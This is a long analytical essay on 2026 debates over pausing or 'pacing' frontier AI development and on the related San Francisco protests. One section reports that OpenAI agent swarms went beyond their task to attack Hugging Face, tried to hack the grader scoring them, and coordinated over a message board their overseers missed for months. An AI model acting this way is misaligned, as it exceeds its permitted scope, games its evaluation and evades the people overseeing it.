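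Favaro and Clark wanted labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Fortune (2026) presumed that the other labs Anthropic had in mind were OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, but those are all American, so Favaro and Clark's condition presumably covers Chinese labs too. That would make it about as demanding as the marchers' condition.

OpenAI was not yet asking for the same thing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI had argued for a different approach in a report published the day before Anthropic's article.

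### The employees' statement of July 28

The two companies' positions had moved closer together by late July, when employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier". The phrase soon came to mean deliberately moderating the speed of AI progress without halting it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

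The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. By September the total had passed 1,300.

Dario Amodei signed the statement. Sam Altman did not sign at launch, but this is probably weak evidence about his views. Mowshowitz reported a day later that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Axios quoted him on "the need to pace it as the models get more capable".

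Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, signed the statement but promised nothing about Anthropic, and a company could endorse the statement without changing its next training run. The signatories wanted Washington to make a slowdown possible and left others to decide later whether one was necessary. However, the tools they asked for are much the same as those the marchers' condition depends on. Mowshowitz called the statement the most important open letter in years, partly because it showed how much support such a letter could get inside the labs.

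### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The argument became more urgent that summer after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it discovered this only after the break-in.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that the agents had also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance, and that individual agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

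Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried about what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was extrapolating from the speed of recent progress, so the date is a guess. The incident is better evidence than the forecast, because OpenAI's staff had missed the message board for months while the models were still fairly weak.

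Similar but less severe incidents had occurred at companies other than OpenAI, including Anthropic, and Amodei wrote that every frontier lab should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

### Slowing down without stopping

On September 11, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs (summarized in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). This was probably the nearest Altman came to the pledge, since he linked OpenAI's conduct to that of its rivals. But he was speaking to staff, he expressed openness rather than a commitment, and he was discussing a slower pace. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* added that OpenAI would seek coordination with other labs but that antitrust law might be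 an obstacle.

Amodei's essay was more detailed, and he ruled out the marchers' demand near the start. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It meant that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators would confirm it. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- every frontier lab gives outside evaluators lasting access, like that of an employee;
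- labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way;
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. The limits on progress would depend on coordination between companies. This condition is in one respect easier to meet than the marchers', because labs in democratic countries could begin without waiting for China.

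Amodei also explained why he had come to want more time. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

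An experiment that Anthropic published in April suggests how much work might fit into that time. The company gave AI agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

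Amodei's comparison with bacteria may explain why he did not want a full pause, even if time is this valuable and labs could use a pause to go on studying their existing models. If researchers learned little about today's models from studying those of 2023, they may learn little about the models of 2029 from studying today's, and would have to keep building better ones to study. This is a reason to prefer pacing only if each new model is safe enough to study.

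### What Altman and Musk agreed to

Altman replied on X within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, as quoted in *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). He called the commitment to independent evaluators a great idea and added, "we will do the same." He promised to match Anthropic on evaluators but did not promise to slow OpenAI down by any definite amount, although the headline *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) could give the impression that he did.

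Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right" and did not say what his own company would do. Just a month earlier, he had given the Cursor staff his reasons for racing. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted him among three chief executives calling for a global slowdown, but his brief statement is weak evidence for that.

President Trump rejected the idea, saying that it would give China an advantage. On September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His opposition mattered because Amodei's second step needed government support. Three days later, Grech complained that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed. That seems unfair to Altman, who had said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, as Constantin (2026)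 reported in *Sam Altman* on September 15. Altman also accepted that shifting the focus to safety would have a downside but thought it would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

In the same statement Altman wrote that pacing is not stopping. Besides allowing less progress, a pause is easier for an outsider to check than a slower pace. During a pause a lab trains no new frontier models, so a single hidden training run is a violation. To tell whether a lab has slowed down, an outsider would have to know how fast it would otherwise have gone, and only the lab can estimate that. Unless the labs agree on a number, such as a minimum time between models, each can truthfully say it is pacing while moving faster than the year before.

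Altman, at least, seems to have looked for something more definite. That autumn he took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to pace AI at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Both companies made their firmest promise about evaluators, the part of the September exchange that would help most with a real pause. Amodei wanted teams from outside groups such as METR to work inside each lab, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. They would examine how the lab trains its models as well as the finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but a lab could ask evaluators it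 had invited to leave. For that reason, Amodei also called on governments to make other frontier labs do the same.

The White House moved partly in this direction on September 29 with its Accord on Super Intelligence. In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to the one Anthropic had taken. He also welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Within about two weeks of calling the case for pacing a conspiracy, the Trump administration had backed something like the first step in pacing. Advocating evaluators falls far short of agreeing to a halt, but if evaluators were working in every American lab, a chief executive could no longer say that he had no way of knowing whether his American rivals had stopped.

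### The essay of November 30

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the time Amodei published the second essay, which made the obstacle Favaro and Clark had described in June a little smaller, at least within the United States. Yet Amodei wrote in it that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believed people could build it safely.

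Amodei's word "infeasible" fits what Anthropic had said before, but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the June article. In it, Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing the technology down effectively would probably be good, and that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. Amodei may have meant only that a pause was undesirable under present conditions, or that a permanent stop was undesirable. But his concern about authoritarian states would not apply to a pause that included them, the only kind the marchers had asked for.

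In parentheses in the same sentence, Amodei also promised that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop." He was speaking as chief executive, he did not write "expect", and he meant a full stop. But the condition depends on Anthropic's own belief and not on what other labs do, so rivals could not bring about such a halt by stopping themselves. Amodei did not say in that passage what evidence would change Anthropic's belief.

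Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (the values a thief would need to copy it) and the quality of its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the delay was not a response to any security incident, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

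By that measure he is right. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over a rival that carried on at full speed, six weeks would use up half of it. The delay was also a small, unilateral halt to one part of the work, which the marchers had not asked for. Anthropic's main argument against stopping had been that its rivals would carry on. The delay suggests that a lab has more room to slow down alone than the labs had been saying. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

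Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones. Amodei described this as a first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

If a lab finished a new frontier model every three months and stopped all research during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 15 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 66 to 99 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. So Anthropic's own rule is mostly a demonstration, while the proposed law might slow the labs considerably.

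Altman published his own proposal a few hours later. "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people," he wrote, as quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). He said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted the labs to agree on the limits, with safeguards in place before each increase.

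A limit of this kind could work like a pause for any lab that reached it, since the lab would have to wait until the safeguards were ready. But someone would first have to decide how to measure a machine's intelligence relative to people's, and where to set the limit. Altman also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so he evidently did not think the labs had reached the limit.

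Demis Hassabis's answer at Davos in January was closer to the pledge than either man's proposal because it addressed a full pause.

### Forecasts, promises and self-interest

Michaël Trazzi's distinction between expecting to pause and committing to pause applies to Anthropic's wording. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause under certain conditions. There was some justification for the weaker verb, because Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause only months earlier, and a company that doubts it can keep a promise does better not to make one. But less than six months after Favaro and Clark wrote this, Anthropic's chief executive called pausing undesirable, and it is unclear whether the company still expects to pause under those conditions. If Anthropic had made a commitment, he would have had to keep it or withdraw it.

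Others thought the companies did not mean it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said of the June article that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", and linked this to its coming sale of shares. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the company of warning about catastrophe and then racing ahead. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he wrote, as quoted by Outlook Business. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quoted the conditional sentence and joked that AI could not slow down because the whole American economy depended on it.

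Much of this reflects a suspicion that labs ask for the regulation that suits them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, was beating OpenAI and was preparing to sell shares. He did not think the industry should police itself. Amodei's September essay gives the suspicion some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let labs do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that keeps every company in its place appeals most to the one in front.

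The labs say in their defence that they have been asking for rules that would bind them too. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead, and that it had argued for regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules for its own benefit. In November he took two positions that a company seeking protection would normally oppose, saying that federal law should mostly leave states free to set stricter rules and that complying with AI laws should not shield a company from lawsuits over the harm it causes.

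Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with Amodei on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These points count against the simplest version of the charge but do not fully answer Karpf, because even strict rules can favor a company rich enough to comply with them, and a sincere chief executive can still be the wrong person to set the pace.

Mowshowitz had a different complaint, about Amodei's defense of building frontier models. Amodei says that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which its good safety practices spread to its rivals. Mowshowitz replied that a company racing for the lead also makes everyone else race faster, and he thought that even Anthropic's standards were far too low. He noted that Amodei himself had admitted that good practices spread to some extent from a company that is not in first place. If so, Anthropic could slow down more than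 it has and still keep some influence.

### What moved the companies

None of the statements quoted above credits the march or any other protest. In September Amodei said he had become convinced because AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack cannot explain Favaro and Clark's June article, which came before it, but that article gives extensive data on how much of Anthropic's work Claude was already doing.

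Employees also put pressure on the companies. Days before Amodei's September essay, an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that unsanctioned actions by models at OpenAI and Anthropic had alarmed many of the labs' researchers. The typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey had already put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, but in 2026 researchers could point to an actual attack.

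The best argument that the march influenced Anthropic is weak. The June article came out eleven weeks after the march and included a condition very like the marchers' own, but industry leaders already knew the idea. Hassabis had accepted it in January, and Holden Karnofsky, who commented on the June article before it came out, had been open to an industry-wide pause in February.

The march could still have worked indirectly, by making it easier for employees to raise the subject. Amodei's account of how companies change supports part of this theory. He wrote that when a few job candidates tell a company they turned it down over some safety practice, the company almost always becomes more interested in that practice. If employees have that much power over the labs, the organizers chose their audience well. But Amodei was describing people who refused a job offer, which hurts a company more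 than a Saturday march does, and so far no employee is known to have signed the July statement or changed jobs because of the march. Axios wrote in July that a campaign once led by skeptics, academics and opponents of data centers now had champions among the labs' own co-founders and chief scientists. The incidents and the speed of progress explain well enough why these people joined later, even without the march.

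The table compares each company's main statements with the pledge.

| Company | Statement | Who spoke | Commitment? | Full pause? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Article of June 4 | Favaro and Clark | No, an expectation | Possibly; slowing down would also fit | Other frontier developers verifiably slow down or pause |
| Anthropic | Essay of September 12 | Amodei | Yes, to embedded evaluators | No | None for the evaluators; limits on progress need coordination |
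| Anthropic | Training delay and 14-day wait, November 30 | Amodei | Yes | No | None |
| Anthropic | "We would stop", November 30 | Amodei | A promise in passing | Yes | Anthropic stops believing that AI can be built safely |
| OpenAI | Remarks to staff, reported September 11 | Altman | No | No, a slower pace | Other leading labs slow down too |
| OpenAI | Reply to Amodei, September 12 | Altman | Yes, to embedded evaluators | No | None stated |
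| OpenAI | Limits on superintelligence, November 30 | Altman | No, a proposal | No, a ceiling that can rise | The labs agree on the limits |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right", September 12 | Musk | No | No | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | Answer at Davos, January (before the march) | Hassabis | No, what he would advocate | Yes | Every other company and country pauses |

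## Later marches: how the demand and the coalition changed

After March, Stop the AI Race held one more march to ask chief executives for the pledge. By the autumn it was appealing to governments instead, starting with San Francisco's in September, then Congress in October and the presidents of the United States and China in November. Most of the March protesters had feared human extinction, but by October the group was working with nurses, climate campaigners and opponents of data centers.

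### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

In April, before any of these protests, attackers struck Altman's San Francisco home twice in three days, first with a Molotov cocktail and then with gunfire. Nobody was hurt. Authorities said hatred of AI had motivated the first attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, 2026). Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, with attempted murder, attempted arson and other crimes over that attack (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026).

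Reporters found loose connections between Moreno-Gama and two protest groups. He had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. Stop AI's Valerie Sizemore said in Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) that he had also asked on Stop AI's server whether he could discuss violence against the founders of AI companies. The moderators told him this would get him banned, and he never came back. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, according to Fortune. Anyone can join a public chat server, so his messages show that he was interested in the subject but not that either group encouraged him.

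No evidence links either attack to Stop the AI Race. The closest connection is that PauseAI belonged to the coalition behind the March protest three weeks earlier.

A broader criticism does apply to the organizers. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that fear of the end times can lead people to do things they otherwise would not. Its example is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who justified almost 20 years of bombings as a way to save humanity from technological disaster. Trazzi did not soften his language after April. At a protest in November, he told the crowd that AI might soon be intelligent enough to kill everyone there, including him.

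It is hard to see what else he could say, given what he believes. People inside the labs speak just as bluntly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Leaving out the worst outcome might make a violent reaction less likely, but it would leave out the main reason for the protest. The organizers have more control over what they tell frightened people to do. On the event page for its July march, Stop The AI Race promised "a peaceful, nonviolent march" and invited people to bring families and dogs. *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, the appeal to lab employees, said police would escort the marchers the whole way.

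A police escort doesn't show whether the attacks made the organizers more careful, since a large march through city streets would probably need one anyway. The attacks did not noticeably reduce turnout, and accounts of the later protests mention no violence.

### July 11: the same pledge, more groups

The organizers first planned the second march for June 27, with the same route as in March, ending with xAI and Dolores Park. It took place on Saturday, July 11, and instead went from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A marching band came along, and the route passed the baseball stadium during a Giants game.

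Google had replaced xAI as a target, so the marchers were now addressing Demis Hassabis instead of Elon Musk. The organizers did not explain the change, but it was sensible, because the marchers could now ask Hassabis to turn his answer at Davos into a commitment by his company. A joint pause would still need Musk's agreement, and he had said less on the subject than Hassabis.

The pledge remained the central demand, with one small addition. Trazzi wanted each chief executive to promise to halt if "every other major AI company (and China)" halted too. The earlier wording, "every other major lab in the world", already included Chinese labs. Naming China separately made the condition depend partly on a government, although Trazzi was still asking only companies for a promise.

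Four days before the July march, Trazzi expected about 200 people. The news site Decrypt later reported a turnout of 200, which may repeat his forecast, while Trending Topics reported about 400. Two people who were there gave vaguer figures that fit either number. Hunter (2026) reported "hundreds" in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, and Sloan wrote of a crowd in the "low hundreds". The turnout was therefore probably at least as high as in March, and perhaps twice as high.

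### What a broader coalition costs

Most of the March protesters came because they knew someone else who was going, and a movement can recruit only so many people that way. Transformer had argued that the AI safety movement needed "normies", ordinary people from outside the field. Trazzi linked to that argument when he announced the July march, which he said 13 groups would join.

Scott Alexander, whom Trazzi quoted, described the participants as about half "from our conspiracy", his joking name for people in AI safety, and half "from random anti-data-center-type groups". Alexander thought such a march basically had to work this way. In addition to the pledge, protesters raised complaints about jobs, housing, energy use and data centers.

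*You Should Come to The AI Protest* told readers that some marchers would care about the water that data centers use, some would refuse to use AI at all, and others would be worried about child suicides and sexual abuse material. But it insisted that the march was about a conditional pause. Its reasons for a pause included the risks that AI would cause a catastrophe, make human labor worthless, and concentrate power in a few hands. A nurse or an illustrator worried about work might share the last two fears without thinking much about extinction, so the two halves of the crowd had more in common than Alexander's description suggests.

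Still, the organizers wanted to attract two groups that might not get along. They valued lab employees most, but the appeal conceded that other marchers would probably shout "Quit Your Job". An uneasy engineer who had come to support a promise by her own chief executive might well find this unwelcoming. The appeal argued that if such people stay home to avoid the noise, "the noise is all that's left". That is a good reason for the engineer to come, but it does not make the coalition any easier to hold together.

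More groups also bring more demands, and a company can choose to meet only the easier ones, which it can't do when there is a single demand. It could satisfy many of the marchers by building a data center that uses less water, or by promising to retrain workers, without changing its next training run.

A single demand can attract outsiders too. Sloan, who would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, was not sure that the danger was as great as the most worried marchers believed. He thought a pause was justified simply because AI was a powerful technology that nobody really understood, with large effects on the economy and human psychology. He would like society to have years rather than weeks to deliberate. He also noted that Anthropic's June statement about a verified slowdown closely resembled the marchers' demand, though "encumbered by a few extra clauses".

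One reader of the appeal agreed with the pledge but did not share the values of many of the groups taking part, and reasoned that joining the march meant endorsing only the pledge. The organizers relied on this in July, when each group kept its own campaign but joined the others for one afternoon to make the same demand. This arrangement works only while the demand stays narrow and unchanged, and in the autumn the demand changed three times.

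### September 17: an appeal to the city

On September 15, three days after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, Trazzi announced a "rapid-response" march for that Thursday. People would rally at OpenAI at 9 a.m., march to Anthropic and finish at City Hall. Thursday was also the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco (Barmann, *Tuesday Morning Topline*, 2026).

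Trazzi wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development within San Francisco. He wrote that Amodei and Altman had called for government help and that the federal government had yet to respond. President Trump had responded the day before by dismissing the case for a slowdown as a conspiracy, which gave the organizers even more reason to turn to the city.

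In his announcement, Trazzi was inconsistent about what the city should do. He first asked it to enforce a pause, but later asked for "a full pacing" of frontier development. The labs do not use "pacing" to mean a pause.

The demand also dropped the condition that other labs stop too, which had made the pledge hard to refuse. A halt in San Francisco would stop work at OpenAI's and Anthropic's headquarters but not at Google's or at any Chinese lab. Both companies could then have objected, as they usually do, that the others would carry on. Trazzi did not say which powers the city would use, or how it would stop a training run in a data center elsewhere. But local marchers can reach city officials much more easily than they can reach the president, and a declaration by the labs' home city would have attracted attention even if it had no legal force.

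About two dozen people attended, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). Dreamforce was not a stop on Trazzi's schedule, so this count may cover only part of the march. The local television station KTVU summarized the protesters' purpose as disapproval of artificial intelligence, the kind of general message that Sloan said would have kept him at home.

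The reading list attached to *You Should Come to The AI Protest* includes Zeynep Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas*, which argues that online tools let movements assemble enormous marches quickly, without building the organization that sustained older movements. Stop the AI Race announced its September march quickly, but the march did not draw an enormous crowd.

### October 20: a demand on Congress

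Stop the AI Race took part in the nationwide walkout of October 20, but Irreplaceable organized it. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labor unions had launched that nonprofit in August. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), Irreplaceable wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and bring about federal legislation. People joined the walkout in 50 cities and on college campuses.

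Irreplaceable's event page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists Stop the AI Race among 18 partners. The others include National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement. David Krueger's Evitable was the only other partner from the coalition that had marched in March. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race was one of the speakers at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. KQED counted about two dozen protesters there, with signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

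The protesters wanted development to stop so that the public and Congress could set rules for AI. A law would cover every American lab, so no company could block the pause by refusing to join. But it would not cover Chinese labs, and the slogan "Freeze AI Now" contains no condition about them. In October, protesters could therefore no longer answer the China objection by pointing to a condition, as they could in March with the pledge.

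In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill of this kind, which would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Irreplaceable's event page quoted warnings about extinction and loss of control from Sanders, another senator, Amodei, Altman and researchers who had worked at their companies. It put these warnings next to complaints about stolen work, lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance. Fear of extinction thus reached a much wider coalition than the March one, but it was presented as one grievance among several, and partly as proof that the companies were reckless.

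Irreplaceable compared its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement. A million people gathered in New York's Central Park in June 1982, and Irreplaceable says Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The comparison fits the March demand better than the October one, because the freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together. It also credits the rally with a lot, since the treaty on intermediate-range missiles came five years later, after a change of leadership in Moscow. *How Social Movements Matter*, also on the July reading list, shows how difficult it is to prove that a movement caused the results people credit it with.

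Two more books on that list support the turn toward Congress. In *The Loud Minority*, Daniel Gillion treats protest as a signal that measurably affects legislators' votes and voter turnout. In *The Advantage of Disadvantage*, LaGina Gause argues that legislators respond more to protest when it is a burden on the protesters and they have few resources. These findings don't show how a chief executive will react to a march past his office, but they suggest that a campaign aimed at Congress does well to include nurses and tenants as well as software engineers.

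### November 14: a treaty between two presidents

Trazzi's group returned to OpenAI's headquarters on Saturday, November 14, with about 150 people. This time they wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning the development of superintelligence. The two leaders were due to meet the following Thursday around the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), drawing on reporting from the news agency AFP, described marchers chanting for a slower pace and carrying signs that called AI a weapon of mass destruction.

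A former software engineer in the crowd, Zack M. Davis, explained the reasoning. If only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China gets ahead. This extended the logic of the pledge from companies to countries and restored what the September and October demands had left out. It also directly addressed Trump's objection that a slowdown would help China, because a treaty binding both countries would not have that effect if each could check on the other.

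The treaty would stop less than the pledge, since labs could keep improving models that fell short of superintelligence. The two presidents would have to agree on what counts as superintelligence. Supporters of the ban would also depend on both presidents, whom a crowd in San Francisco can do little to pressure.

There was a reasonable case for turning to governments once the chief executives had begun to ask for government help themselves. By November, Altman had already spoken up about the danger, so marchers didn't need to demand that he do so. But none of the chief executives had pledged to stop if everyone else did. By addressing their demand to Trump and Xi, the marchers outside OpenAI gave up some of the pressure on Altman to say whether he would.

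### Saturdays and weekdays

| Date in 2026 | Place | Lead organizer | Turnout | Who should act | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, July 11 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Stop the AI Race, with 13 groups announced | 200 to 400 | Chief executives | Pause if every other major lab does |
| Thursday, September 17 | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall (as planned) | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | Mayor and Board of Supervisors | Declare an emergency and enforce a pause in the city |
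| Tuesday, October 20 | OpenAI, one of many sites nationwide | Irreplaceable, with 18 partners | About two dozen at OpenAI | Congress | Freeze development until there are rules |
| Saturday, November 14 | OpenAI | Stop the AI Race | About 150 | Trump and Xi | Treaty banning superintelligence |

The protests for the pledge and the treaty drew more people than the appeals to the city and Congress, but the day of the week explains the difference at least as well as the demands do. Both Saturday protests drew 150 people or more, as the March march probably did, and both weekday ones drew about two dozen. QuitGPT's protest at OpenAI on Tuesday, March 3, drew about three dozen. September's march was also announced only two days ahead, and people who wanted to join the October walkout could choose a site closer to home.

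The figures also do not show that a broader coalition brings a bigger crowd. The October protest had the longest list of partners and one of the smallest crowds at OpenAI, although the national total must have been far higher. The July march had both a broad coalition and a large crowd, but it was held on a Saturday after months of preparation. The pattern is awkward for a group that hopes to influence lab employees, because very few protesters come on the days when employees are most likely to be at the office.
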